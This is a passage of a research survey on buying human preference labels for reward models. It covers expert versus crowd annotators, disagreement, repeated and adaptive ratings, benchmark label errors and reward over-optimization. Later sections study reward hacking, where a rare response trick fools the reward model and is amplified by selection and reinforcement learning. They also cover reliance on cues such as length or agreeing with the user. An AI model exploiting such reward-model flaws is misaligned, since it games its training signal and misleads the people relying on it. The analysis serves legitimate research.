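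Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students were at least three points apart on the scale. In the rating format 10% of items were ambiguous, and in the comparison format 13% were, but they were mostly different items. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25, where 1 means identical sets and chance alone would produce a little more than 0.1. The sizes of the disagreements in the two formats were also only weakly correlated across items (0.2).

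The same two people judged each item both times, and their disagreements usually did not recur, as they should have if they reflected stable differences in taste. When Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the ratings into preferences, the students made the same choice in both formats only 60% of the time, while two different students made the same choice in the comparison format 59% of the time. After correction for chance, people agreed with themselves somewhat more than with each other, but much of the apparent disagreement between two annotators may be one annotator's indecision.

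The instructions probably added to this. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, so a student might think about accuracy when rating a single response and about tone when comparing two. A developer could reduce such disagreement by stating which quality matters, but this risks forcing agreement that is not real, as Aroyo and Welty describe. In either case, if a developer finds contested items with one question and then asks experts a different one, many of those items may no longer be contested.

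Dsouza and Kovatchev also labelled the comparisons with pairs of language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The models agreed strongly with each other, and the few items they disagreed on were almost never the ones that divided the students, with an overlap below 0.07. Larger models may behave differently, but this result is another reason not to treat AERO's success with committee disagreement as evidence about prompts that divide people.

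### Disagreement among experts

Experts do not always agree. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues had specialists with at least five years' experience score about 300 product ideas that language models generated from patents. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For technical validity, which should depend most on facts, alpha was −0.03 for patents on language processing and −0.28 for patents on materials chemistry. The experts agreed more on innovativeness, where alpha was 0.33 and 0.46 respectively.

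Hirota and colleagues report more agreement when they checked only whether two experts put the same ideas in the top half of their scores. They divided the number of ideas that both experts put there by the number that at least one did. Two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would score about 0.33, and at least one of the reported values is no higher, so the improvement is less clear than the report suggests.

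On most dimensions, a language model predicted an expert's scores better when given examples of that expert's past scores than when given examples from different experts. This is stronger evidence that the experts had real standards, because if the scores were mostly noise, it would not matter whose examples the model was given. Averaging the scores of such experts may produce a standard that none of them holds.

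Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts from the same line of work who scored patent-based business proposals. They measured how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could reproduce each expert's exact scores, not how often the experts agreed with each other. Without any examples, the model matched one expert 34% of the time and another only 2%. Fine-tuning on a few of an expert's scores improved the match for most experts, but no method reached 50% for any of them.

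Lin and colleagues asked each expert to write down the criteria behind their scores. Adding these criteria to the background information used to adjust the model lowered its accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for one. This may be because the experts rely on judgement they cannot put into words. They also wrote their criteria after they had finished scoring, so some may have described reasons they had not used.

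When experts rescored proposals after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. These shares are all multiples of one eighth, so they could come from as few as eight scores. It is still plausible that experts often change their scores, and if so, a single expert label on such a question depends partly on when the expert gave it.

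Lin and colleagues conclude that models match experts less well on dimensions that require outside knowledge or value judgements. The model matched 36% of scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Random guessing on a five-point scale would match 20%, so the 4% suggests that the model consistently used a different part of the scale from the experts. Hirota and colleagues found that innovativeness was among the dimensions on which their experts agreed more, while the experts hardly agreed at all on technical validity. The two studies used different experts, but together they suggest that a question can be difficult for a model and fairly clear to experts, or the reverse.

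### What an expert can settle

Aroyo and Welty, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, and Plank make a good case that disagreement is informative, but that does not mean experts should label the items on which people disagree. If a developer bought 2,500 expert labels at $4 each, all on diverging comparisons like those in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, errors would play a part in only 350 to 600 of them. In most of the rest, a lawyer or physician would be judging whether an answer should be longer, use headings or sound more like Lewis Carroll, questions on which their opinion is no more useful than any other user's.

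Other disagreements call for a decision by the developer. Zhang and colleagues used one of their distributional models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of them, the models differed over whether to comply. The developer has to choose a policy for such prompts and apply it consistently, and an expert can inform that choice by explaining what harm an answer could do. Eight of the 50 prompts were underspecified. The developer can train the model to ask what the user means, but this may lower its scores on current evaluations. In six of the eight cases, one of the models asked for clarification, and the benchmark's AI judge marked that response as the loser in five.

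The case for sending experts to contested prompts is stronger in specialist fields. The prompts in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 come mostly from general use, and some, such as a request for help choosing a necklace, rarely need a professional. Errors probably cause a larger share of the disagreement on questions about tax or drug interactions. If errors were involved in 60% of those disagreements, obtaining one expert label on an error-related disagreement would cost about $7, compared with $29 at MultiPref's 14%. None of these studies measured that share for professional prompts.

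Finding the disagreements also costs money. In MultiPref, 39% of comparisons diverged, and errors contributed to 14% of those, or about 5.5% of all comparisons. With four crowd labels per comparison at $1.30 each, finding one comparison affected by error costs about $95 in crowd labels. Expert labels for the contested comparisons found along with it add $29. An expert labelling random comparisons at $4 each would come across one for about $73. Screening with repeated crowd labels therefore makes sense only if errors are more common, the crowd labels are cheaper, or the developer needs those labels anyway.

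Advocates of repeated labels can reply that a developer has no other way to learn which kind of disagreement a prompt produces. This is a good reason to repeat labels on a sample, but the labels alone seldom identify the cause, and Zhang and colleagues had to read the responses to find it. Gruber and colleagues describe another approach, in which annotators explain their labels and a second round of annotators judges whether each explanation is valid. An explanation that nobody accepts suggests an error, while accepted explanations for opposite labels suggest a real difference in interpretation or taste.

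Comparing groups of annotators can also help explain why they disagree. If crowd workers split on a drug question but three pharmacists independently choose the same answer, the crowd's disagreement was probably due to error, and similar prompts are worth sending to experts. If the pharmacists split too, a fourth is unlikely to settle the matter, and the developer should check whether the prompt leaves out something they need, such as the patient's weight. At $4 a label, having three pharmacists each label 100 contested comparisons would cost $1,200.

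Even a well-designed sample of contested prompts will miss mistakes that everyone makes. If three independent crowd workers each have only a 40% chance of rejecting a tempting wrong answer, all three will agree 28% of the time, and 77% of those agreements will be on the wrong answer. To find such mistakes, the developer has to send experts some comparisons on which all the workers agreed.

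## One rating on many prompts or many ratings on a few

The number of ratings a developer should buy for each comparison depends on whether the goal is to correct individual labels, compare two models, measure how raters' opinions are split, or train a reward model.

### What a majority vote repairs

Suppose a comparison has a right answer and each annotator independently picks it with probability p. The majority of three annotators is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). Using three ratings instead of one therefore raises the probability of a right answer by p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

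| One rating | Majority of three | Majority of five | Errors that three ratings remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 72% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 28% |
| 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 5.5% |

Extra ratings improve a label's accuracy least when the comparison is most contested. If each annotator is right 55% of the time, a majority vote needs about 160 annotators to be right 90% of the time. Going from one annotator to three adds the most percentage points of accuracy when each is right about 79% of the time. Real annotators also share misunderstandings, so the actual gains are usually smaller.

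Three crowd ratings at $1.30 each cost $3.90, almost the same as one expert rating at $4. If the expert is right 95% of the time, each crowd worker has to be right at least 86.5% of the time for their majority to do as well. On a question that crowd workers get right only 70% of the time, one expert rating is much better value than three crowd ratings.

### Measuring a split and measuring an average

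Repeated ratings of the same prompt are more useful when the developer wants to know how opinion is divided. If 55% of people prefer response A, one rating can't show that opinion is split. Ten ratings estimate the share who prefer A with a standard error of 16 percentage points, and 100 ratings reduce it to 5.

The first few ratings add the most. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) used dialogue datasets in which three annotators had labelled the emotion in each utterance, and predicted one annotator's held-out label from the others. On the IEMOCAP dataset, the first of the other labels raised the typical probability given to the held-out label by 79%, and the second raised it by another 25%. On EmoWOZ, the increases were only 20% and 7%.

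A developer who wants only an average over all prompts should spread the ratings out. Let σ_b² be the variance between prompts in the share of people who would reject the model's answer, and σ_w² the average variance of a single rating within a prompt. With N prompts and K independent ratings of each, the variance of the estimated average is

σ_b² / N + σ_w² / (NK)

If the total NK is fixed, the second term stays the same and the first grows with K, so one rating per prompt gives the most precise average. Suppose people reject 30% of answers on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between prompts. With 1,000 ratings, the standard error is 1.4 points if 1,000 prompts get one rating each and 2.4 points if 100 prompts get ten each.

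This assumes that new prompts are free. If a prompt costs c_p and a rating costs c_r, the best number of ratings per prompt is √(σ_w² c_p / (σ_b² c_r)). In the same example, if a physician charges $40 to write each case and $4 to rate an answer, the best number is six or seven.

### Simulated comparisons of two models

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studies how to divide a fixed number of ratings when the aim is to show one model is better than another. Its simulator first draws, for each item, the share of people who would choose each label. It then generates K human ratings, K responses from model A and K from model B. Model A follows the human shares exactly, while model B follows a mixture of those shares and random noise. Because A is better by construction, a good design should detect the difference.

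They fitted the simulator to five sets of human labels:

- the toxicity of 107,620 social media comments
- the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, from a dataset called DICES
- the offensiveness of 4,554 items, judged by people in 21 countries, from a dataset called D3code
- two questions about 2,000 job-related tweets

They varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500. The table covers the case where noise makes up 30% of model B's mixture. For each measure, it gives the smallest total that produced a statistically significant difference and the number of ratings per item that gave the strongest result at that total. Accuracy compares the most common human label with the model's most common label, while total variation compares the shares of all the labels.

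| Data | Accuracy: total | Accuracy: per item | Total variation: total | Total variation: per item | Items this leaves for total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| Tweets, first question | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 | 6 |
| Tweets, second question | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

Accuracy usually worked best with more items, and total variation worked best with far more than ten ratings per item. Suppose 70% of people and 70% of model A's responses call a comment toxic, but noise lowers model B's share to 64%. With one rating and one response from each model, A matches the human label 58% of the time and B 56%. With 100 of each, the majority is almost always "toxic" for the people and for both models. Accuracy then cannot separate A from B, but total variation still can because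 it compares the shares, 70% and 64%.

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual three to five annotators are often too few, that evaluators often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough. The last column of the table is a reason to be cautious about that total. For the toxicity data, 1,000 ratings are enough if 120 people rate each of about eight comments, but eight prompts are too few to judge a model. The simulator also draws every item from the same distribution, so it doesn't account for the chance that a test set contains no prompts about drug doses.

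Other results from the simulator are less favourable to large panels. With 2,500 ratings on the toxicity data, model A had the better total variation in 86% of runs when each of 2,500 comments got one rating, 77% when 250 comments got ten each, and 87% when ten comments got 250 each. The broadest design did almost as well as the deepest and covered 250 times as many comments. Confidence intervals for total variation were also narrowest with ten or fewer ratings per item on all five datasets. Large panels are easiest to justify when the developer needs to know how people divide on particular prompts.

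### Annotators who rate many items

The simulator treats every rating as if it came from a new person. In practice, each annotator rates many prompts, and a strict one tends to be strict on all of them. If annotators' rejection rates differ with a standard deviation of 10 points and four experts share the work, the estimated average rejection rate has a standard error of at least 5 points, however many prompts they rate.

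To account for this, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. On DICES, where the same 123 people had rated every conversation, the best number of ratings per item for comparing label shares rose from 40 to 100, the largest number they tested, so the true optimum may be higher. On the toxicity data, it rose from 9 to 20, and the total needed rose from 500 to 1,000.

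For accuracy on the toxicity data, one rating per comment was still best, but the total number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500. On DICES, 40 ratings per item worked best for accuracy, although the earlier simulator had favoured one. Accuracy therefore does not favour more items on every dataset. When Pandita and colleagues reduced the noise in model B to 20%, no total up to 50,000 ratings was enough to separate the models by accuracy on DICES. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, likewise find that five to ten responses per item are not enough for many common measures.

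Evidence from expert annotators suggests rating more items rather than collecting more ratings per item. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in translations of 181 documents from English into German and Chinese. Three translators rated each translation, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings.

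The stable ranking probability measures how often a repeated study would support the conclusions of the first. It is the share of pairs of studies in which every statistically significant difference in the first has the same direction in the second. Studies with one rating on each of n documents consistently had a higher stable ranking probability than studies with two ratings on each of n/2 documents.

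The translators' disagreements explain part of this. The correlation between two translators' rankings of the systems averaged 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese on single documents, but 0.69 and 0.85 over all the documents both had rated. Much of their disagreement therefore averages out over more documents, even if only one translator rates each one.

Riley and colleagues also found a way to improve stability without extra ratings. Having the same translator rate every system's version of a document roughly doubled stability for German, compared with assigning versions without restriction. A developer who collects scores instead of comparisons could do the same by giving one expert all the responses to a prompt.

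The study only compared one rating with two, and only for ranking systems. But scoring a single translation reliably takes at least 15 ratings from crowd workers, according to a 2015 paper by Graham and colleagues that Riley and colleagues cite.

### Repeated ratings as training data

The best design for an evaluation may be a poor one for training, because a reward model learns across many similar comparisons, where random errors can partly cancel out. As a rough guide, for a model that averages over similar items, N labels with accuracy a and independent errors are worth N(2a − 1)² error-free labels. By this measure, 3,000 single ratings with 70% accuracy are worth 480, while 1,000 majority labels, each from three such ratings, have 78.4% accuracy and are worth 323. Keeping the three ratings separate would avoid the loss from voting but would still cover only a third as many comparisons.

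In an analogous problem from search, *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) compares ways to divide a fixed number of labels when training a model to find relevant passages. Labelling one passage for every query gave better rankings at the top of the results than labelling up to four passages for fewer queries. This supports broad coverage but gives no evidence on how to handle unreliable annotators, because a language model supplied the labels and the extra ones marked additional passages instead of rechecking the same one.

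Repeated ratings also buy a better label at a higher price, and whether the label is worth the price can depend on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) priced good labels at $1 and weak ones at 10 cents, then fine-tuned models on five classification tasks. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best from $256 to $1,024, and buying only good labels worked best above that. The prices were arbitrary, but the pattern suggests that a developer who already has plenty of noisy labels gains more from improving their quality than from adding more.

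Repeated ratings are more clearly useful when a model is meant to learn how people disagree. In *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?*, Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (2023) used a few examples with several labels each to train a model that predicts how much annotators will disagree. They then collected more ratings where this prediction differed most from the classifier's own uncertainty. A comment likely to split annotators evenly would get more ratings if the classifier was confident in one label, but not if the classifier already predicted an even split.

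This reduced the number of ratings needed by at least 24% on average across several datasets. Ordinary uncertainty sampling did worse than random choice on tasks with a lot of disagreement, which fits the theory that another label adds almost nothing when raters are already known to be evenly split.

In *ACTOR*, Wang and Plank (2023) gave a classifier a separate output for each annotator and used the whole group's uncertainty to choose what to label. On two datasets, the classifier predicted labels and represented uncertainty about as well as one trained on all the annotations, with 70% less annotation. Neither study trained a reward model. Zhang and colleagues' standard reward models failed to learn which comparisons divide people, even with several labels per comparison. A developer who buys repeated ratings to learn this therefore also needs a model that can represent disagreement.

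### Buying another rating only when the first ones disagree

A developer can vary the number of ratings by prompt. The simplest adaptive scheme collects two ratings and adds a third only if they differ. If the first two match, a third cannot change the majority, so the final label is the same as if every prompt had three ratings. The average number of ratings is 2 + 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that each annotator is right. This average is 2.18 when p is 90% and 2.50 when p is 55%, so the scheme uses 27% fewer ratings than always collecting three on the easier comparisons and 17% fewer on the most contested ones.

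The third rating can also come from an expert. If crowd workers are right 90% of the time and the expert 95%, two crowd ratings plus an expert to settle disagreements cost $3.32 on average and give the right label 98% of the time. If crowd workers are right only 70% of the time, the same scheme costs $4.28 and is right 89% of the time, so going straight to the expert is cheaper and more accurate.

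More elaborate schemes use a model to decide whether an example needs another rating. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a method that stops collecting ratings for an image once the estimated confidence in its label passes a threshold. In simulations, this method labelled about 23% to 50% more images with the same number of ratings. *ActiveLab* (2023) proposes a method that scores labelled and unlabelled examples together, so each round can collect another label for an old example or a first label for a new one.

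In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) cancel scheduled ratings that are likely to disagree with the majority. They used about a million ratings from 94 annotators, who answered questions about street images, such as whether an object was a human being. The platform had already adapted the number of ratings per question, from 5 to 12, to the question's difficulty. Their model uses the image, the annotator and the type of question to predict the risk that a scheduled rating will disagree with the majority. The method cancels a high-risk rating only if the question already has at least three ratings and no more than 20% of them are in the minority.

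With hourly model updates, the method cancelled 35% of ratings, saved about 92 hours of work and left more than 99.9% of the majority labels unchanged. Cancelling the same share at random changed more labels. An earlier version of the study reported a more aggressive strategy that cancelled 60% of ratings and preserved over 96% of the majority labels.

These questions were easy, with only 4.2% of ratings in the minority. If each annotator agrees with the majority 95.8% of the time, the first three ratings will match on 88% of questions. At the 66% agreement of the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study, the first three ratings would match on only 33% of comparisons, leaving far fewer early opportunities to cancel ratings.

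Adaptive schemes also bias measurements of disagreement. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A. If the developer always collected three ratings, 37% of such comparisons would look unanimous, but if it stopped after two matching ratings, 58% would. The developer can avoid this bias by calculating disagreement from only the first two ratings, or by collecting a fixed number of ratings on a random sample.

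The bias in Liao and colleagues' method is harder to correct because the method cancels ratings according to how people are likely to vote. With the same 70/30 split and 11 scheduled ratings, all 11 would favour A only 2% of the time if none were cancelled. But if the model predicted every dissenter correctly, the method would cancel every later rating for B whenever the first three favoured A, so at least 34% of these comparisons would look unanimous. Data collected this way would be unsuitable for training a model to predict how people divide.

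Liao and colleagues also measure quality by agreement with the original majority, so their results cannot show whether that majority was right. They acknowledge that dissenting ratings can contain useful information. A pharmacist who regularly overrules the crowd would have the same record of disagreement as a careless annotator. If three crowd workers agreed on a tempting but wrong dose, the model would probably cancel the pharmacist's rating.

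## Where reward models make errors, and what more labels there achieve

Repeated ratings show where people disagree. A developer also needs to know which comparisons the reward model gets wrong, and can look for them directly with an error analysis.

### Finding the errors

Before training a reward model, the developer sets aside some labelled comparisons, and afterwards counts how often the model gives the preferred response in them the higher score. A model with 90% overall accuracy could be nearly perfect on recipes and close to guessing on drug doses, so the developer then calculates accuracy separately for each category of prompt.

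The developer can then compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives a response a 95% chance of winning, that response wins 95% of the time. If it wins only 80% of the time, one in five of these confident predictions is wrong, and an uncertainty rule would send none of them to an expert. Reward models are also overconfident on comparisons that divide people, so someone has to read the misses to see which are real mistakes.

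Some of a reward model's apparent errors will be errors in the test labels. Suppose the model is right about 95% of comparisons, and 10% of the test labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. The model will disagree with the labels on 14% of comparisons, and the label will be wrong in 68% of those cases. A developer who treated every disagreement as a weakness in the model would buy more labels mostly where the model was already right. With 1,000 held-out comparisons, having experts re-check all 140 disagreements at $4 each would cost $560.

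In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) use models' answers to choose which reference answers to re-check. They had 114 models answer about 21,000 benchmark items and estimated each model's general ability. For each item, they fitted two curves for the chance that a model chooses the reference answer. One curve approaches 100% for the most able models, and the other falls to zero. If the falling curve fits better, the reference answer is probably wrong.

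The method flagged 874 items, and 81% of them had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. AI judges made these assessments, although people reviewed the items at the top of the list. The method also cannot distinguish a wrong label from a question on which the best models all make the same plausible mistake, and an expert would be most useful on those questions.

### RewardBench 2

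Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased requests from real users. In most categories, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The "Ties" questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several correct answers. A good reward model scores all of them above every wrong answer, without scoring any one correct answer much higher than the others.

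The best average in the original study was 84.1, for an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork AI. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 86.5 for an experimental version of the same model. *VERA* (October 2026) still cites 82.1, the score of an older model, as its published reference. The table gives the experimental version's scores and the share of items that Land and Bikel flagged as probably mislabelled.

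| Category | How the benchmark's builders identified the good response | Score | Items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Two AI judges agreed | 87.9 | 10% |
| Precise instructions | A program checked a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 67.8 | 21% |
| Mathematics | Majority vote among models, then a check by hand | 83.1 | 9% |
| Safety | An AI judge applied rubrics, with human checks | 97.3 | 7% |
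| Focus | Models answered a slightly altered prompt to produce the bad responses | 99.2 | 10% |
| Ties | The researchers wrote the questions and checked the answers | 83.9 | Not tested |

With these scores, the model would miss about 156 prompts outside Ties, and 90% of those misses would be in factuality, precise instructions and mathematics. Some of these misses don't obviously call for experts, since a program can check, for example, whether an answer contains the letter u. In mathematics, Malik and colleagues found that some reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat some built on Llama models ten times the size. The underlying model's ability therefore matters a great deal, and a few thousand preference labels may not change it.

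The near-perfect score on Focus is suspicious. If most of the flagged labels are wrong, a judge that made no mistakes would score only a little above 90%. Land and Bikel found that Skywork's standard 8-billion-parameter model agreed with flagged labels on preference benchmarks 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. The Skywork model may have seen benchmark items in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks.

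Higher benchmark accuracy also does not guarantee a better language model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results in RLHF. RewardBench 2 scores predict performance well when the reward model is used only to choose among finished responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks, and the models' scores on this task had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

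Benchmark scores were a much weaker guide to how well reward models worked in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model, and those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good results. Results dropped sharply if the reward model and the language model were trained from different starting models, or if the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. A developer could buy labels that raise benchmark accuracy by 15 points and see no improvement in the language model, when labels on the prompts used in reinforcement learning might have helped.

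### Four kinds of error

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for wrong labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which crowd workers had labelled. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different orders. For each comparison, they calculated how much higher each model scored the response labelled as better, then averaged the ten differences to get the comparison's preference strength. It was negative for about 25% of the comparisons, which means that the models on average scored the other response higher even after training on the label.

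The researchers next split the data into tenths by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing on held-out labels, those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing, and the rest did better. Reversing the labels in the two weakest tenths improved the models trained on them, so most of those labels were probably wrong by the standard of the remaining data. Reward models trained with corrections for doubtful labels also made reinforcement learning more stable and produced language models that responded better to harmful prompts, with a smaller improvement in helpfulness.

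GPT-4 mostly agreed with the reward models. It agreed with 96% of the labels on the 500 held-out comparisons with the greatest strength, 54% of those with a strength near zero, and 16% of those with the lowest. If GPT-4 was right, an expert who checked that last group at $4 a comparison would correct one label for about every $5 spent. With a quarter of all labels wrong, checking comparisons at random would cost $16 per correction.

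But the method treats any label that conflicts with the general pattern as a mistake. If a quarter of the crowd workers preferred short answers, many of their labels would also have negative strength, and reversing them would erase a real preference. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) makes the related point that labels are less consistent on complex or ambiguous prompts. An expert can tell mistakes from preferences when the question is factual, so correcting wrong labels on specialist questions is a good use of expert time.

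Near-ties are different because an error does little harm. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of programme. The average reward gap was 0.003. An expert has nothing to add here, but annotators can easily record how strong their preference is. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models on grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". The models learn which range of reward gaps corresponds to each grade, so the label "slightly better" moves the gap towards a small value instead of continually widening it. The predicted grade was within one level of the annotator's about 85% of the time.

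Reward models also rely on surface cues such as length. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the correlation between score and response length was 0.27 to 0.47 in reward models trained to have no length bias. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, since longer answers can be better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two methods of reducing the correlation also lowered accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer response. It also warns that suppressing length can shift the training pressure to other cues, such as agreeing with the user or sounding confident.

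A benchmark can fail to detect this reliance. *UNMASK* (2026) found that length and formatting distinguish many of the bad responses in RewardBench 2's Focus category, and that apologetic refusals are a strong cue in Safety, so some of the high scores in those categories could come from the cues. Ordinary expert comparisons may reinforce the reliance, because experts respond to such cues too, as the lawyers' preference for long answers showed.

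Comparisons between a short, correct answer and a long, wrong one would help more. The benchmark RM-Bench uses such pairs, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scored 92% when style favoured the correct answer scored only 54% when style favoured the wrong one. Even these pairs need checking, because a detailed answer with one planted error can still be better than a very brief one. Land and Bikel flagged 32% of the hard chat items in RM-Bench, partly for this reason. An expert could confirm that the short answer is better.

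The remaining errors occur on prompts or responses unlike the training data. In *VERA*, for example, further training on general preference data without a specific safety objective reduced an 8-billion-parameter AI judge's accuracy on the Safety category from 81% to 50%. A 14-billion-parameter judge's Safety accuracy fell from 81% to 57%, but its average over all categories rose from 67.1% to 67.4%, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the loss.

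When a reward model makes errors because its training data lacks some kind of prompt, the natural remedy is to label more prompts of that kind. Malik and colleagues found that one public dataset helped reward models with focus and safety while another helped with factuality, and that combining them raised the average score for every base model they tried. Experts are needed only if the missing prompts require their knowledge, as questions about drug doses do.

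### Why rare errors grow during training

Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a trick that makes the reward model score it above any honest answer. The trick has almost no effect on the reward model's average accuracy. But if the developer generates 16 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, that response contains the trick 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 responses, this rises to 63%. Reinforcement learning also favors the trick because it trains the model to produce high-scoring responses.

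In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect. A large "gold" reward model took the place of people and labelled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. As the researchers selected or trained responses more strongly for a small model's score, the gold score first rose and then fell. For picking the best of n responses, the gain in gold score followed

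d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected responses have moved from the starting model's usual output, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar decline in DPO and related methods, so removing the separate reward model does not avoid the problem.

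More labels reduced over-optimization, but reward models of every size did hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. At $4 per expert label, a $10,000 budget would buy 2,500, just above that threshold. Current reward models start from much better language models and may need fewer labels, but it still makes sense to add expert labels to a large, cheap dataset instead of relying on them alone.

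Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the number of labels matters. Their theory limits the best possible gain in true reward to roughly

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds ln(pM), further optimization gains nothing, and with an imperfect reward model it can do harm. Doubling the labels therefore justifies raising K by only about 0.7.

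A test of the theory used labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. As the number of labeled comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain closely followed √(ln M), which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered just two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. A developer who labels one pair per prompt could see a different curve.

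The theorem assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without knowing anything about their rewards, and the experiment added prompts in a fixed order, so this result doesn't show that extra expert labels are of little use however they are chosen. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection and tests on human labels to future work. Their result is a reason to look for better ways of choosing comparisons, but it doesn't predict how well those would work.

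*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), explains why the age of the labels matters. Annotators usually compare responses from the starting model, but as training changes the language model, it writes responses that the reward model has seldom or never seen. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences perfectly, the version that best fits the old responses will generally not be the best for the new ones, even with unlimited labels on the old responses.

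Ackermann and colleagues name new human comparisons as one remedy but consider them too slow and expensive. They instead reweight the old comparisons. For each of the two responses, they divide its probability under the current model by its probability under the starting model, then multiply the two ratios to get the comparison's weight. A comparison counts 16 times as much if the current model is four times as likely as the starting model to write each response, and a quarter as much if it is half as likely. Retraining the reward model with these weights improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks.

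Reweighting needs no new labels, but a few old comparisons can end up with most of the weight, and it cannot show what people think of a trick that no old response contained. Labeling the current model's outputs can show this. Asghari and colleagues' experiment with Gemma also suggests that such labels help, since collecting them on updated outputs brought a large improvement even with random pairs.

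Developers can also use selection to find the errors. If one response in 1,000 contains the trick, an expert who labels 200 random responses has an 18% chance of seeing it. If developers first use the reward model to select the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses to each of 200 prompts, about 126 of the 200 selected responses will contain it. Comparing each selected response with an ordinary response to the same prompt would cost $800 at $4 per expert label, plus the computing cost of 200,000 responses.

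### Letting the misses choose the next labels

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a large test of error-driven annotation. Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets and kept 26 million after checking. In the first stage, people verified a "gold" set and language models labelled a larger "silver" set. The researchers then trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones.

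The system used the reward model's errors and confidence to choose what to label next. It retrieved up to eight similar comparisons from the unlabelled pool for every gold comparison the reward model got wrong. For a correct prediction made with probability p, it retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which gives four at 60% confidence and one at 95%. Language models then labelled the retrieved comparisons, with similar human-verified examples in their instructions. The team repeated this for eight rounds and accumulated about a million comparisons. A second stage processed the remaining millions automatically, and sent a comparison to stronger language models if the reward model's prediction differed from the existing label.

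In the ablations, which remove or change one part of the method at a time, human checking accounted for most of the improvement. In the first round, filtering the data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Adding similar human-verified examples to the language models' instructions raised the score by 0.9 points over plain language-model labelling.

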